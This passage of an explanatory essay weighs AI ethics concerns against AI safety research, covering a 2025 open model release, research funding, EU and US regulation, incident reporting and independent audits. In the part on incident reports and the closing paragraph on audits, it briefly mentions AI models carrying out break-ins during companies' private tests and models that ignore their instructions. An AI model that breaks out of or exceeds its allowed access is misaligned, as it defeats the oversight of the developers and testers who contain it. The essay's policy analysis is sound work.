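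The formula covers only accidents and misbehaviour. If a company deliberately uses a model to do harm, making the model more obedient could increase the harm. Alignment research therefore can't replace the accountability that critics of scale demand, but holding a developer accountable doesn't by itself give it a method for fixing a model that ignores its instructions.

Some technical problems matter to both groups. Training on human feedback mostly hid the dialect prejudice that Hofmann et al. measured, and O'Brien et al. describe the same weakness in safeguards against dangerous knowledge. A method that changed what a model has learned, not just what it readily outputs, could help with both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds other overlaps, such as between ethicists' work on transparency and safety researchers' work on interpreting a model's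 internal activity.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that AI safety cover every harm from AI systems, and considers the worry that research on catastrophes would then get lower priority. A broader definition doesn't settle how to divide the money, and people would still disagree about how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says she once asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. He replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could.

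Many critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harm. The best direct evidence is against this, at least for individuals. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. Governments and funders might still respond differently, since they divide fixed budgets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, because ChatGPT could explain both the talk and the investment. But it accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms.

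### One release and both sets of questions

The models that O'Brien's group published in August 2025 make a useful test of what each reading would want to know about a release.

| Question | Who asks it | Public answer |
|---|---|---|
| What text did the models learn from? | Critics of scale | Yes, the training sets are online |
| Did the writers consent? | Critics of scale | No |
| How much energy and carbon did training take? | Critics of scale | Partly, enough for a rough energy estimate |
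| How well do the models handle minority dialects? | Critics of scale | No |
| What are the models for? | Critics of scale | Yes, research on safeguards |
| What did the filters remove? | Both | Partly, the amount and type of text |
| Can outsiders check the results? | Both | Yes, the models and code are online |
| How much compute did training take? | Safety researchers | Yes, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule |
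| Which dangerous abilities do the models have? | Safety researchers | Partly, biology knowledge only |
| Do the safeguards survive tampering? | Safety researchers | Yes, with the attacks that defeat them |

At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, training one of these models would take about 18,600 chip-hours and 14 MWh of electricity, roughly 1% of what GPT-3 used. The compute is also below every legal threshold described earlier, including the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so none of those laws required the researchers to answer these questions, though they answered most of them.

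The two readings conflict over the withheld text. O'Brien's group chose not to release the documents they had filtered out, because a ready-made collection of them could help someone retrain the models. But outsiders need to see those documents to check whether the filter removed too much medical research. Giving approved auditors private access would largely address both concerns.

### Where the priorities compete

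Research funding is limited, so projects compete for it. O'Brien's group ran their filter for a day and a half on 80 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, and developed it on chips donated by a cloud company. Training InkubaLM, the small model for African languages, took about 3,100 chip-hours. A donor with 3,000 chip-hours could have supported roughly one of these projects. Both amounts are tiny compared with what the industry uses, so increasing the total would ease the competition more than dividing it better.

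Regulators' staff face the same choice. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had to enforce both the training-data summary requirement and the safety duties for the most capable models. An official who spends a week checking a summary against a company's records can't spend that week on the company's hacking tests. The two jobs also need different experts, so the Office's hiring will affect which rules it can enforce well.

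The scope of a bill can also force a choice, because each extra group it covers may bring new opponents. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 in 2025 by removing models below the compute threshold, so the bill doesn't help people harmed by unfair decisions from a small welfare or hiring model. But a legislature can pass more than one bill, and California's law on training-data disclosure took effect in the same month as SB 53.

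### Where they don't compete

Both readings benefit when developers disclose how they filter training data. O'Brien et al. (2025) noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. Critics of scale need those details to see whose writing the filter removed, and safety researchers need them to judge whether it worked. Mitchell (2024) told a US Senate committee that developers can be transparent without giving trade secrets to competitors.

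Reports of accidents are useful whatever kind of harm they describe. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on a form for reporting harm from AI, aimed at dangerous companion apps. The institute, which was behind the pause letter, was thus helping families report the kind of present harm that critics had accused it of neglecting. But the public can't report a break-in that happens during a company's private tests, so developers should also be required to report.

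Both groups also want outsiders to examine the companies. The pause letter called for independent audits, and Illinois now requires outside evaluation of frontier models. They still disagree, mostly about who should do it. Gebru told The Paper that METR's work on the models' break-ins wasn't a real audit, and that experienced cybersecurity specialists should inspect the companies' security practices. A law could meet much of her objection by barring auditors who have financial ties to the company and requiring auditors to examine the company's conduct as well as its models.
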